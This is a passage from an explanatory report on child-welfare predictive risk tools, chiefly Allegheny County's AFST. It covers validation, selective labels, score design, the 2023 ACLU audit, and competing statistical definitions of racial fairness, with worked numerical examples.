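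In a stricter check of version 2, Vaithianathan and colleagues counted only hospital encounters after the referral and compared children above the county's high-risk threshold with everyone else. The odds of an abuse injury were 1.46 times as high in the high-risk group, a real but much smaller difference. The ratio was 1.23 for Black children and 1.60 for other children. The placebo test, which used cancer encounters, showed no clear link overall. Among children who were not Black, however, the odds of a cancer encounter were 1.68 times as high in the high-risk group, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.16 to 2.43. A high score was therefore linked to cancer about as strongly as to abuse injuries in this group, which should not happen in a placebo test. This may be chance, or seriously ill children may meet more professionals who report concerns.

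The test also does not match the tool's use, because hospital records capture physical injury and the county uses the score only for neglect referrals. A child who goes hungry or lives in a filthy home may never go to an emergency department because of it. The hospital data support the claim that high-scoring children face more danger on average, but they cannot show that removal was the right response for any of them.

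A New Zealand model used facts known at birth, such as the mother's age and any criminal sentence, to predict a confirmed finding of maltreatment. NEJM Journal Watch noted doubt about whether such predictions merely reflect "surveillance or reporting bias". *Injury and Mortality Among Children Identified as at High Risk of Maltreatment* addressed this doubt by applying the model to children born in 2011. Children in the top tenth of scores were more likely than others to die, including from inflicted injuries, and to go to hospital, according to 2 Minute Medicine, a digest of medical research.

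In the Denver area, Vaithianathan and colleagues found that children who scored 17 or more were 3.9 times as likely as others to later have a case for a death or near-death. The ratio was 5.63 for Hispanic children and 1.40 for Black children, though the numbers were too small to establish a difference. This check is less independent than Pittsburgh's because the incident data came from the state's own child protection system.

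### Missing outcomes

A model that predicts removal has to learn from past removals, and these mostly follow investigations. When screeners dismiss a report, nobody finds out what an investigator would have seen. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem, because the label, or recorded outcome, exists only for cases that an earlier decision selected.

In a simple example, two kinds of family, A and B, have the same true risk. In each group of 1,000 referrals, 100 would end in removal if the agency investigated everyone. Screeners distrust B families and investigate most of them, but they investigate A families only when the call sounds alarming. No removal in this example happens without an investigation.

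| | A families | B families |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would end in removal if investigated | 100 | 100 |
| Investigated | 200 | 750 |
| Removals | 60 | 90 |
| Removals per investigated referral | 30% | 12% |
| Removals per referral | 6% | 9% |

A and B families have the same true risk, 10 percent, but a model trained only on investigated referrals will rate A families as much riskier. If the model is instead trained on all referrals, with dismissed calls counted as safe, it will rate B families as riskier. More data of the same kind would not help, because the missing outcomes are not missing at random.

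The AFST's developers knew about the problem and chose to train on investigated referrals. For version 2 they had 82,211 child-referral records and used the 45,801 in which the agency had screened the child in. The model therefore estimates the chance of removal *given an investigation*, but the county shows its score for every kind of call, including those that screeners used to dismiss. If screeners noticed something in the caller's account that never reached the database, the estimate for those calls may be wrong.

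Some of the missing outcomes can still be observed, because someone may call again about a screened-out child. In Allegheny, 5 percent of screened-out children entered foster care within two years, compared with 13 percent of screened-in children. Douglas County's researchers used such cases as a partial check. They scored old referrals and found that staff had screened out more than 40 percent of the children with the top score. Of those children, 27 percent were referred again and entered care within two years, compared with 0.3 percent of the children with the lowest score whom staff had screened in. The score evidently contained information about families whom staff had screened out. The test somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because it covers some of the same period as the data used to build the model.

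### How scores change later data

Once an agency starts using scores, they affect who gets investigated and therefore which removals the next model learns from, creating a *feedback loop*. Suppose two neighbourhoods, North and South, each produce 1,000 referrals a year, and one in ten investigations in each ends in removal. Out of habit, the agency investigates 600 referrals in North and 400 in South, which leads to 60 and 40 removals. A model trained on removals per referral puts the risk at 6 percent in North and 4 percent in South. The agency follows the scores and investigates 700 referrals in North and 300 in South. The next model learns from 70 and 30 removals and puts the risk at 7 and 3 percent, doubling the gap even though the families have not changed.

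Training only on investigated referrals, as Allegheny does, would break this loop, since the removal rate per investigation stays at 10 percent in both places. A loop could still form through the predictors, because Version 2 counts earlier case openings and confirmed findings. A family investigated because of a high score may end up with a longer record and a higher score next time.

Feedback can also push scores down. Suppose 40 of 100 families with some warning sign would lose a child without help. The agency helps these families because their scores are high, and its services prevent 30 of the removals. A model retrained on these families would put their risk at 10 percent, and the agency might then withdraw the help that had kept the children at home.

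In Allegheny, the AFST's scores could affect the records used to build its later versions. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports that after the tool's launch, screeners investigated fewer of the lowest-scoring referrals and more of the highest-scoring ones. Version 2 mostly escaped this effect because its developers used referrals from 2010 to 2014 and followed the outcomes only until July 31, 2016, and the tool went live in August 2016. But using older data is also risky, because they describe the county before Pennsylvania changed its reporting law. Developers of later versions have to choose between records that the tool has not influenced and records that reflect how the system works now.

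## From records to a score and a recommendation

A hotline worker in Allegheny County enters the details of a referral and runs the AFST with one click. The software looks up everyone named in the referral, estimates each child's chance of removal, converts the estimates to scores and shows the worker a single result. The arithmetic is simple, but some of the steps determine which families the county investigates by default. Critics say these steps are policy choices that the developers treated as technical details.

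### How the model weighs the records

Version 2 of the AFST uses *logistic regression*, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no event. Each predictor has a weight. The software multiplies every predictor by its weight and adds the results to a fixed starting number:

total = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₂₆x₁₂₆

The x's are facts about the referral, such as the number of earlier referrals, or a 1 if a parent has been in the county jail and a 0 if not. The b's are the weights. Because the total can be any number, a second formula turns it into a probability between 0 and 1 (e is about 2.718):

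probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

Suppose the starting number is −2.0, each referral in the past year adds 0.3, and being under one year old adds 0.5. These weights are invented; the county provides the real ones on request. A baby with two referrals in the past year has a total of −0.9, or a 29 percent probability of removal. If a parent's time in jail adds another 0.4, the total rises to −0.5 and the probability to 38 percent.

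The developers had 451 candidate predictors. With so many, ordinary logistic regression tends to pick up coincidences in the old cases that don't recur in new ones. They therefore used *LASSO*, a version of the method that penalises large weights. It looks for the weights that make this sum as small as possible:

prediction error + λ × (the sizes of all the weights added together)

The number λ (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty. A predictor keeps a nonzero weight only if it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. Version 2 kept 126 predictors. A weight does not show that the predictor causes removals. When two predictors contain similar information, LASSO may keep one and discard the other, so the selection depends partly on chance.

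Vaithianathan and colleagues compared LASSO with ordinary logistic regression, random forest and XGBoost. The last two combine hundreds of decision trees. They fitted each model to 32,224 records of investigated children and tested it on another 13,577. The table gives the AUC, which here is the chance that a model ranks a child who was later removed above one who was not. It also shows how each model would have performed under the county's rule for flagging high-risk referrals.

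| Method | AUC | Referrals flagged | Flagged referrals with a removal | Referrals with a removal that were flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.640 | 23.4% | 35.4% | 39.3% |
| LASSO | 0.760 | 23.8% | 47.6% | 53.7% |
| Random forest | 0.763 | 25.1% | 47.6% | 56.6% |
| XGBoost | 0.758 | 26.2% | 46.2% | 57.4% |

According to the text of the same report, about 43 percent of the referrals LASSO flagged ended in a removal. The higher figure also appears in *Prediction Learning Prevention in Child Welfare Part 2* (2020), a set of webinar slides from the American Public Human Services Association (APHSA).

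The last three methods performed about equally well. The developers chose LASSO partly because staff can install and check a list of weights much more easily than hundreds of linked trees. Random forest would have caught only about 3 percent more of the referrals that ended in a removal, and it would also have flagged more families.

A model that does well on old records can still give wrong scores at the hotline. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) describes several problems with the first version. Its designers had asked for about 1,000 variables, many of them near-duplicates with separate code, so correcting one mistake could mean editing many scripts. Some code searched database tables that are filled only later in a case, instead of the temporary tables that hold the information during a call. When the coding of mental health diagnoses changed,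 some variables became much more or less common than in the training data, and analysts had to spot this themselves because no automatic check existed. The county was building one in 2019.

### One score for the whole household

The software next converts each probability to a score. To set the scale, the developers ranked child-referral records from 2010 to 2014 by predicted probability and divided them into 20 equal groups. A child who scores 20 has a predicted probability in the range of the top 5 percent of those records.

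The score is therefore a rank. A score of 20 does not mean that the risk is twice that of a 10 or that removal is nearly certain. In the version 2 test data, about 55 percent of children with a score of 20 were removed within two years. A worker who sees the needle at the red end of a green-to-red scale could easily assume the figure is higher.

Each child on the referral gets a score, but the worker sees only the highest. This makes high scores more common among households than among children. By design, 15 percent of children score from 18 to 20. If three children's scores are independent, the chance that all three score below 18 is 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 61 percent, so the household has a 39 percent chance of a score of 18 or higher. With five children, that chance is 56 percent.

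Siblings have related scores because they share parents, an address and often a history with the agency. If their scores were always identical, the household's chance of counting as high risk would stay at 15 percent however many children it had. The true figure for a family with three children lies between 15 and 39 percent. Rittenhouse and colleagues report an average of 2.3 children per neglect referral, and under the version 2 rule about 24 percent of referrals counted as high risk.

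Using the highest score is defensible because the screener makes one decision for the whole referral, and an average could hide one child in serious danger behind two who are safe. Even before the county had the AFST, its policy was also to assess every child on a referral. But a household score of 18 does not mean that the family is among the riskiest 15 percent of families, though a worker might reasonably assume it does. The developers could have corrected this by ranking households against other households or by showing a separate score for each child.

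### What the accuracy figures mean

The developers first reported an AUC of 0.769 to 0.783 for version 1, which the county later corrected to 0.70. The first figures were too high because siblings could be split between the training and test data, even though no child appeared in both. The model could then do well on a test case partly because it had learned from a brother or sister with the same parents and records.

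For version 2, the developers kept all the children on a referral together when they split the data. The AUC was 0.760 (95 percent confidence interval 0.748 to 0.771). It was 0.744 for Black children and 0.774 for other children. These figures are not for version 3, which Rittenhouse and colleagues describe as the most recent version, dating from July 2019.

In its FAQ, the county says that the model outperforms digital mammography in women without symptoms. This comparison is not very informative, because AUC measures how well a test ranks people. Two tests with the same AUC can differ greatly in how often a positive result is right and in what happens to people when it is wrong.

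How often a positive result is right depends heavily on the *base rate*, the share of all cases in which the event occurs. Munro (2019), a British professor of social policy, gives an example in *Predictive analytics in child protection*. Suppose 10 of every 100 families are abusive, and a tool correctly flags 90 percent of abusive families and correctly clears 80 percent of the others. It will flag 9 abusive families and 18 others, so two-thirds of the flagged families will be false positives. Munro notes that even professionals commonly overlook the base rate when they interpret a test.

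The same calculation works for the AFST. The published results for version 2 imply that about 21 percent of the referrals in the test data ended in a removal, and that the flag wrongly picked out about 16 percent of the rest. The second column below shows the results if the flag had the same error rates but only 5 percent of referrals ended in a removal.

| Per 1,000 referrals | 21% end in removal | 5% end in removal |
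|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and a removal follows | 113 | 27 |
| Flagged, but no removal follows | 125 | 150 |
| Not flagged, but a removal follows | 98 | 23 |
| Share of flags followed by a removal | 48% | 15% |

The model ranks families equally well in both columns, but a flag means something different in each. This matters in Allegheny because the test data covered only investigated referrals, and the removal rate among children whose referrals screeners dismissed is the 5 percent mentioned earlier. That rate is low partly because those referrals were not investigated, so the 15 percent is only an illustration. Still, 48 percent is probably too high for all calls.

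Even in the first column, the flag misses almost half of the referrals that end in a removal.

### The high-risk and low-risk protocols

The county attaches a default decision to some scores. Under the *high-risk protocol*, a referral goes to investigation unless a supervisor decides otherwise and explains why in writing. Under the *low-risk protocol*, the default is to screen the referral out, but a screener can choose an investigation without a supervisor's approval. In both cases the worker sees a label instead of the score. For all other referrals the worker sees the score and no recommendation.

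The rules have changed over time. *Predictive Risk Algorithms* (2024), the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' review of research on the tool, gives the current ones.

| Period | High-risk protocol | Low-risk protocol |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 to late 2018 | Removal score of 18 or more, then called a "mandatory screen-in" | None |
| Late 2018 to October 2019 | Score above 17 and a child under 16 on the referral | Score below 11 and every child at least 12 |
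| Since October 2019 | Unchanged | Score of 12 or less and every child at least 7 |

Published accounts differ slightly. For example, Vaithianathan and colleagues include children aged 16 in the high-risk group, but the message on the worker's screen reads "under age 16".

The statistics do not require a cut-off at 18. The county says it set the original threshold to capture as many as possible of the children at heightened risk of a fatal or near-fatal injury. That aim is sensible, but it does not determine the exact threshold. With a lower one, the county would flag more children who are later removed, but it would also send investigators to more homes where no removal follows. The county's leaders and the public should decide how to weigh one against the other.

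The low-risk protocol also makes errors. In the test data, 4.1 percent of referrals met the original LASSO rule for low risk, and 7.6 percent of those had a child who was removed within two years. That is well below the overall rate of about 21 percent, but one in 13 is not negligible for families that the software recommends leaving alone. The current rule admits higher scores and children as young as seven, so it must cover many more families, and the old error rate may not apply to them.

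These changes also make the tool harder to evaluate. In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023) date the full introduction of the LASSO score to October 27, 2019, the same month the county widened the low-risk protocol. They warn that they cannot fully separate the score's effect from that of the policies introduced with it.

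### The 2023 audit

The most detailed outside examination of the model comes from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a nonprofit that applies statistics to human rights questions. The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* (2023) argues that design choices in a tool like the AFST are in effect policy decisions, even though nobody debates them as policy.

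The county gave the auditors nearly the same 2010 to 2014 records that the developers had used for version 2, with about 800 variables. It also gave them the weights for several versions and three months of live data from early 2021. They did most of their analysis on the model in use when they received the data in July 2021, which they call V2.1. They say the county had moved to V3 by the time they wrote, but Rittenhouse and colleagues date version 3 to July 2019. The two groups may be numbering the versions differently. Both treat V3 as the latest version, and the county's current web page says the tool is still in use but doesn't give a version number.

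The auditors begin with a footnote in the developers' first report, where the developers call the cut-off for keeping a variable "rather arbitrary" and say it came from "trial and error". LASSO has since replaced that cut-off, but someone still has to use judgement to set the penalty. According to the auditors, the developers chose the strongest penalty whose AUC was within one standard error of the best. This is a common convention, but another choice would have produced a different list of predictors.

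#### The scale and the household score

The auditors object to both the 20-point scale and the use of the highest score. They describe a call about a five-year-old who scores only 5. The other children in the family, aged 10 and 15, score 10 and 18. Because the oldest child scores 18 and is under 16, the whole family falls under the high-risk protocol.

The county says that many high-risk referrals involve older children with long agency histories, and that the allegations often do not feel like abuse or neglect to screening staff. It also says hospital data show that these children face a higher risk of serious injury, including self-inflicted injury. So a high score may correctly identify a teenager who needs help, while investigating a younger sibling's care is the wrong way to provide it.

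The auditors compared six ways of scoring families and measuring outcomes to see how much the design matters. They assigned scores to each child, to the alleged victim, or to the household, using either its highest score or its protocol label. They measured the outcome as the removal of the individual child or of any child in the household.

When each child kept a separate score, Black and non-Black families were spread fairly evenly over most of the scale. Household scoring raised everyone's scores, but it raised Black households' scores more. Under the protocol rule, 33 percent of Black households were classified as high risk, compared with 20 percent of non-Black households. The auditors counted a household as Black if anyone on the referral was recorded as Black, so larger households were more likely to be counted as Black. But Black households also scored higher on average than non-Black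 households with the same number of children, so size alone does not explain the gap.

The auditors also say that the developers generally tested the model on individual children, although the county applies it to households. In tests closer to actual use, the tool sometimes had a lower AUC, a higher false positive rate and larger racial differences. This criticism is fair for the headline AUC but less fair for the high-risk protocol, because Vaithianathan and colleagues reported how often a flagged referral led to the removal of any child on it.

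#### Jail, probation and disability records

The auditors then retrained the model without certain groups of predictors. Their version had an AUC of 0.739 with all the predictors and 0.737 without juvenile probation records. In 1,000 pairs of children, each with one child who was later removed from home and one who was not, the model would rank about two fewer pairs correctly without those records. Leaving out the behavioural health records, or all the tested groups at once, also lowered the AUC by less than 0.01.

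Someone had a juvenile probation record in 27 percent of referrals involving Black households, compared with 9 percent of other referrals. Dropping the predictors based on these records would have cut the share of affected families labelled high risk by more than 10 percent.

V2.1 had three predictors based on use of public behavioural health services: whether the alleged victim had any history, whether the alleged perpetrator had any, and how many days had passed since a parent last used the services. The auditors call these disability-related because many mental health conditions count as disabilities in US law. They looked for people who were identical on every predictor except the alleged perpetrator's history. Those whose alleged perpetrator had a history scored between zero and three points higher. Three points can raise a family's score from 15, where the worker has full discretion,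 to 18, where investigation is the default. The auditors found several such matches but do not say how often this predictor raises a family's score enough to make investigation the default. They also report that version 1 and V3 use diagnoses of particular disorders, which V2.1 did not. These findings do not settle whether disability law allows such predictors.

These results are good evidence that the county could drop some of its most contested records without lowering the AUC much. They do not show what would happen at the high-risk threshold, because AUC averages over the whole range of scores, and two models with almost the same AUC can flag different children. The auditors call AUC an imperfect measure. A county considering removing the records would need to check how many children each model catches at scores of 18 and above.

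#### Features that families cannot shed

Some predictors record whether a person has *ever* been in the county jail or on juvenile probation. The auditors point out that nothing the person does later can change these. If a parent was held in jail once, even on a charge that led to no conviction, the record still counts in every later referral. The jail feature affected 65 percent of referrals involving Black households and 40 percent of others. Version 1 also used records of whether people had ever been eligible for public benefits, which affected 97 percent of referrals involving Black households and 80 percent of others, but V2.1 did not use those records.

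Household scoring adds to the effect, since each extra person on a referral raises the chance of finding an old record. Among referrals listing five or more people, the high-risk protocol would have flagged 47.4 percent of Black households and 30 percent of other households.

Removing the "ever" features again lowered the AUC from 0.739 to 0.737, but in these large households the racial gap shrank only from 17.4 to 15.6 percentage points. The features add little accuracy, which makes such permanent marks hard to defend, but removing them leaves most of the disparity in place.

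### The county's and developers' replies

The auditors asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 and had received none when they published. The county's 2024 research review defends the AFST at length without mentioning the audit, but the county and the developers have answered several of the same criticisms elsewhere.

The county says that a family's score is not permanent because it changes as the underlying data change. This is true of the total score, since many predictors look back only 90 days to 18 months, and the score of a family with no new contact will fall as old events drop out. But it does not answer the auditors' narrower point, because an "ever in jail" feature, once set, never changes back.

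Part of the dispute over race comes from an error in HRDAG's *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool*, a summary of the group's work on the audit. It lists race as a factor in the score, but the AFST does not use race as a predictor. Allegheny County Department of Human Services says it left race out because including it did not make the score more accurate, and accepts that other predictors, such as criminal justice history, are correlated with race. HRDAG's error does not undermine the audit's findings, which concern those correlated predictors.

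The developers' main answer is that the audit makes the wrong comparison. It shows that the model would recommend investigating Black households more often than others, but screeners were already doing that before they had a score. Rittenhouse and colleagues find that the racial gap in screening decisions narrowed after the county introduced the tool. Two of the three researchers built the AFST and disclose an interest in a data consulting company, which is a reason for caution about the result, though the study went through a journal's peer review. Their finding is compatible with the audit's, because a tool can reduce an existing disparity and still contain features that make the remaining disparity larger than necessary.

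The Allegheny County Department of Human Services says it may replace the single number with several scores for different outcomes, to give screeners a better sense of what the risk is. That would address part of the complaint about the scale, but it would not by itself change the practice of judging a household by its highest-scoring child.

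## Measuring fairness between groups

The protocol rule in the ACLU's audit would have flagged 33 percent of Black households and 20 percent of other households. Some people would call that gap unfair in itself. Others would first compare how often the flags were right in each group, or how many families the tool flagged by mistake. Statisticians have a formula for each of these definitions of fairness, and a tool that satisfies one will often fail another.

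### Four definitions

In the formulas below, Y = 1 if the target outcome occurs (for the AFST, a removal within two years) and Y = 0 if it does not. F = 1 if the tool flags the case and F = 0 if it does not. S is the score, and P is a proportion. A tool meets a fairness definition if the formula gives the same result in every group.

| Measure | Formula | Moral idea |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | P(Y = 1 given S = s), for every score s | A score should mean the same thing whoever gets it |
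| False positive rate | P(F = 1 given Y = 0) | Families in which the outcome would not occur should face the same chance of a mistaken flag |
| False negative rate | P(F = 0 given Y = 1) | Children who face the outcome should have the same chance of being missed |
| Flagging rate | P(F = 1) | No group should bear more scrutiny than another |

*Potential Biased Outcomes on Child Welfare and Racial Minorities in New Zealand* (Barmomanesh and Miranda-Soberanis, 2023) lists these definitions along with several others and reports that there is no agreement on when to use each one.

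People in different positions have reason to care about different measures. A hotline worker needs calibration, because if a score of 18 means a 30 percent chance of removal in one group and 50 percent in another, a worker who treats every 18 alike is unknowingly applying a different risk standard to each group. A wrongly suspected parent has more reason to care about the false positive rate. Flagging rates are the easiest to check because this doesn't require waiting to see what happens to the children, but equal rates may not reflect real differences in danger. One analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (2022) estimated that following the AFST's score alone in 2016–18 would have meant screening in 71 percent of Black children and 51 percent of White children in cases where staff had discretion.

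### Why the definitions conflict

Suppose an agency receives 1,000 referrals from each of two groups, A and B. The outcome would occur in 10 percent of A's referrals and 20 percent of B's. In both groups the flag catches 60 percent of those cases, and half of all flags are right. (For a yes-or-no flag, the share of flags that are right takes the place of calibration.)

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
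| Flagged, outcome occurs | 60 | 120 |
| Flagged, no outcome | 60 | 120 |
| Not flagged, outcome occurs | 40 | 80 |
| Not flagged, no outcome | 840 | 680 |
| Share of flags that are right | 50% | 50% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 60 of 900, or 6.7% | 120 of 800, or 15% |
| Flagging rate | 12% | 24% |

Among families in which nothing would have happened, those in group B are more than twice as likely to get a flag as those in group A, even though the tool does not misjudge group B. Group B has twice as many true cases, so it gets twice as many flags. Half of those flags are wrong, and they fall on a smaller number of families in which nothing would have happened.

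The agency could bring B's false positive rate down to 6.7 percent by cutting the mistaken flags from 120 to 53. If half of the flags were still right, the tool would then catch only 53 of B's 200 cases, down from 120. If it somehow still caught 120, flags would be more reliable in B, where 69 percent would be right, than in A, where 50 percent would be. If the agency instead equalized flagging rates, with 120 flags in each group and half of them right, the tool would catch 60 percent of the cases in A but only 30 percent in B.

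The conflict does not depend on these particular numbers. If p is the share of a group's cases in which the outcome occurs and v is the share of flags that are right, then

false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × (1 − false negative rate)

For group A this gives 0.1/0.9 × 1 × 0.6, or 6.7 percent. If two groups have the same v and the same false negative rate but different values of p, their false positive rates must differ. The only exceptions are a flag that is never wrong and a flag that catches nobody.

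*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017), a study of predicting reoffending, showed that fairness criteria of this kind cannot all hold when outcome rates differ between groups. The news organisation ProPublica had reported in 2016 that COMPAS, a risk tool used in American courts, had a much higher false positive rate for Black defendants than for White ones. In an earlier version of the paper, Chouldechova (2016) argued that such differences follow directly from using a tool without predictive bias on groups that reoffend at different rates. She did not conclude that they are harmless, because if courts punish people with high scores more severely, unequal error rates produce unequal punishment.

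An investigation is harder to classify as a harm or a benefit than a prison sentence is. It can frighten and humiliate a family, but it can also bring help or get a child out of danger. A higher flagging rate may therefore burden a group, protect its children, or both, and none of the fairness formulas distinguishes between these possibilities.

### The 2018 audit of the first AFST

The developers and Chouldechova tested the first version of the AFST for racial fairness and published the results while it was still in use. The county replaced that version late in 2018, so the figures don't describe the current tool, but they are still a useful example of the measures in practice. In *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening*, Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2018) rebuilt the model from part of the county's data and tested this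 copy on 14,417 held-out records of investigated referrals.

The copy was poorly calibrated at the top of the scale. Fifty percent of the Black children who scored 20 entered foster care within two years, compared with 30 percent of the White children with that score. A White child with a score of 20 had about the same risk of placement as a Black child with a score of 18. Calibration was also poor for scores of 1 to 5. A random forest model that the team was considering as a replacement had a similar problem at the top but smaller differences at the bottom.

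At the highest score, the model overstated the risk of removal for White children relative to Black children, the opposite of what many critics would have expected. By this measure, a single threshold for everyone was stricter on White families.

False positive and false negative rates, however, varied considerably between racial groups at the threshold then planned for the new version, which would have flagged the riskiest 25 percent of cases. Mixed-race children had significantly higher false positive rates than the others. Chouldechova and her co-authors warn that this could make mixed-race families seem over-investigated, though they add that an investigation may be justified even if no removal follows. They also note that narrowing any of these gaps would worsen some other measure, and they leave open which trade-offs are worth making.

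The model ranked children about equally well within most racial groups, as measured by the AUC. The ACLU's auditors object that an AUC for each group leaves out comparisons between groups. Suppose a model ranks Black children perfectly against one another and does the same for White children, but puts every Black child above every White child. Both AUCs would be 1.0, even though Black children who stayed safely at home would rank above White children whom a court later removed. The auditors therefore used a *cross-AUC*, which compares removed children in one group with children in the other group who stayed at home. On this measure, the model in use in 2021 did significantly worse for Black people. The auditors do not consider this result conclusive, because they think no such metric can establish that a tool is fair.

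### Why leaving race out does not settle the matter

The AFST does not use race as a predictor, and neither did the prototypes that researchers built for New Zealand. Barmomanesh and Miranda-Soberanis call this approach "fairness through unawareness" and consider it ineffective, because other variables can carry much of the same information. A postcode can indicate race where neighbourhoods are segregated. In Allegheny, 69 percent of the referrals with a juvenile probation record involved a Black household, according to the ACLU.

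The New Zealand work also shows how easily a gap can be misread. Māori children made up 69 percent of those with the highest 5 percent of risk scores in one model, but only 61 percent of those known to have been maltreated by age two. Barmomanesh and Miranda-Soberanis present this as a sign that the model identifies too many Māori children. It may be, but a calibrated model can produce the same gap. If a larger proportion of Māori children are at high risk, they will make up a larger share of the top scores than of all maltreated children, some of whom have low scores. A better test would compare how often maltreatment followed among Māori and other children with the same score.

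That test requires data on ethnicity, as do most methods for correcting an unfair model. Developers can adjust the training data, add a fairness condition to the learning procedure, or change the finished scores. Chouldechova and colleagues considered recalibrating the AFST's scores within each racial group, which would have corrected the mismatch at 20. But it would have given different scores to families of different races whose records were otherwise identical, and many people would call that discrimination. The county's outside ethics reviewers were willing to accept race as a predictor if it substantially improved the predictions, but it did not.

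Even a model with no racial proxies would score families by what happened to other people with similar records. Economists call this *statistical discrimination* when a caseworker does it with a few visible facts, such as an address. Chouldechova and colleagues concede that a predictive model is a formal version of the same practice, although it uses hundreds of facts and predicts better. The only way they see to avoid it is to allow only predictors that demonstrably cause the outcome, which they expect would make the model less accurate.

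### Errors in the target outcome

Calibration and both error rates compare the tool's output with the recorded outcome. If the record is biased, these measures are biased too.

Suppose that 100 Black and 100 White children score 20, and that 30 in each group are in serious danger. The agency and the courts remove the 30 White children in danger. Because they are quicker to act against Black parents, they remove the 30 Black children in danger and 20 others. An auditor who sees only the removals will find rates of 50 percent for Black children and 30 percent for White children, as in the 2018 audit, and conclude that the score understates the danger to Black children. Raising Black children's scores to correct this would send investigators to still more Black families. The 20 needless removals would also count as correct flags, making the false positive rate for Black children look lower than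 it is. The auditor would be right if 50 of the Black children really were in danger, but removal records alone cannot show whether they were.

The formula for the flagging rate does not include the recorded outcome, but the model that produces the flags was trained on past removals, so any bias in those removals can still affect who gets flagged.

Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a thought experiment called the *oracle test*. They imagine an oracle that always knows which children will enter foster care. It would make no errors in any group, and would pass every test in the table except equal flagging rates. Any remaining objection to using the oracle must concern something other than accuracy. One such objection is that placement may track severe maltreatment more closely in some racial groups than in others, because callers, screeners and investigators treat the groups differently.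 Others are that the oracle's predictions would not show why a family is at risk or whether any service would help.

### Income and disability

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), a study of how Allegheny's screeners used the AFST, names both income and race as particular concerns. Chouldechova and colleagues also ran their tests for poverty and sex, and report in a footnote that they found no strong indication of predictive bias.

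A score can be calibrated and still miss children whose families have few public records. Suppose 1,000 referrals concern families who pay for their own health care and have never used a public service, and 50 of these would end in removal. A model with no useful information about these families will give each one the group's average risk of 5 percent. The score is perfectly calibrated, since 5 percent of the cases end in removal, but the tool flags none of the families and misses all 50 cases. All of the flags, correct and incorrect, go to poorer families, whose records let the model distinguish between them. An agency can only detect this by comparing error rates by income as well as calibration.

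Fairness between disabled and non-disabled parents is harder to test because an agency needs to know who is disabled before it can compare the groups. In Allegheny's records, disabled parents with private care would end up in the comparison group. The first version of the AFST also used eligibility for Supplemental Security Income, a federal benefit for poor people who are disabled or elderly, which can serve as a proxy for disability.

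The ACLU's comparison of otherwise identical people, in which a behavioural health record added as many as three points, isolates the effect of a single fact on the score, which the group measures do not. A tool can have equal error rates for disabled and other parents and still add points for behavioural health treatment. The county could defend the extra points by showing that removal is more common among families with such a record. That defence would fail if investigators remove children from disabled parents more readily than from other parents whose children face the same danger.

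### How economists compare decision-makers

To find out whether staff treat similar children differently, researchers need to know what would have happened to each child at home, which nobody can observe for children in foster care. *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem in Michigan, where chance largely determines who handles a case. The state hotline sends each call to the screener who has waited longest, and most local offices assign investigators in rotation. Staff who work the same shift or area therefore get similar mixes of families, but some remove far fewer children than others.

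When an investigator removes almost no children from their homes, the later records of the children in that investigator's cases show roughly what would happen if every child stayed at home. As a proxy for future maltreatment, the researchers used investigators with low removal rates to estimate, for each race, the percentage of children who would be the subject of another investigation within six months if left at home. The estimates were 12.9 percent for Black children and 14.1 percent for White children.

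They could then work out how often staff acted in cases with and without future maltreatment, and combine the racial gaps:

unwarranted disparity = (1 − m) × gap among children without future maltreatment + m × gap among children with it

Here m is the overall share of children with future maltreatment. The gap among children without future maltreatment is a difference in false positive rates, and the gap among those with it is a difference in the share of true cases caught. The measure therefore applies two of the fairness definitions above to human decisions.

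It also conflicts with calibration in the same way. In the example of groups A and B, the two gaps are 8.3 points and zero, so the unwarranted disparity is 0.85 × 8.3, or about 7 points, even though a flag is equally reliable in both groups. This conflict does not explain the disparity in Michigan. Estimated future maltreatment there was slightly lower among Black children, so staff who judged risk accurately by group would have removed White children more often.

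They did the reverse. For children with the same potential for future maltreatment, the results were:

| Decision in Michigan | Black–White gap | Relative size |
|---|---|---|
| Screening in a call | 5 percentage points | 8% |
| Removal after an investigation begins | 1.7 points | 50% |
| Removal, counted from the original call | 1.1 points | 55% |

Screeners accounted for only 13 to 19 percent of the final gap. The screening estimate comes from 206,570 calls between 2017 and 2019, and the investigation estimate from 244,576 investigations between 2008 and 2019.

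Among children who would have come to the agency's attention again, staff removed 7.9 percent of Black children and 3.9 percent of White children, a gap of 4 points. The gap among the other children was only about 0.5 points, but they are far more numerous, so they still account for a large part of the overall gap. Because the gap is widest among the children at greatest risk, Baron and colleagues suggest that the agency may be leaving too many White children in dangerous homes, rather than taking too many Black children from safe ones. Both White and Black investigators were less likely to remove children of their own race who were at risk of future maltreatment, which suggests that staff give parents of their own race the benefit of the doubt.

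This reading depends on foster care being good for the children concerned. Earlier research in Michigan, partly by the same economists, found that placement improved schooling and reduced later criminal convictions among children whose removal depended on which investigator they got. Results elsewhere may differ. The calculation also leaves out how much parents value keeping their children.

The proxy can also be biased. If people report Black families too readily, it will overstate Black children's risk, and the method will understate the disparity. Baron and colleagues tried several other proxies, including confirmed findings, and got similar results. They also left out sexual abuse cases and families with another report in the past year, because offices do not assign these cases at random. Many of the families that a hotline tool scores highest have such recent reports.

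*Unwarranted Racial Disparity in U.S. Foster Care Placement* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2024), a national study, estimated an unwarranted disparity 42 percent larger than conventional methods suggest. The disparity varied between states, and it declined from 2008 to 2020, mainly because agencies put fewer Black children with potential for future maltreatment into foster care.

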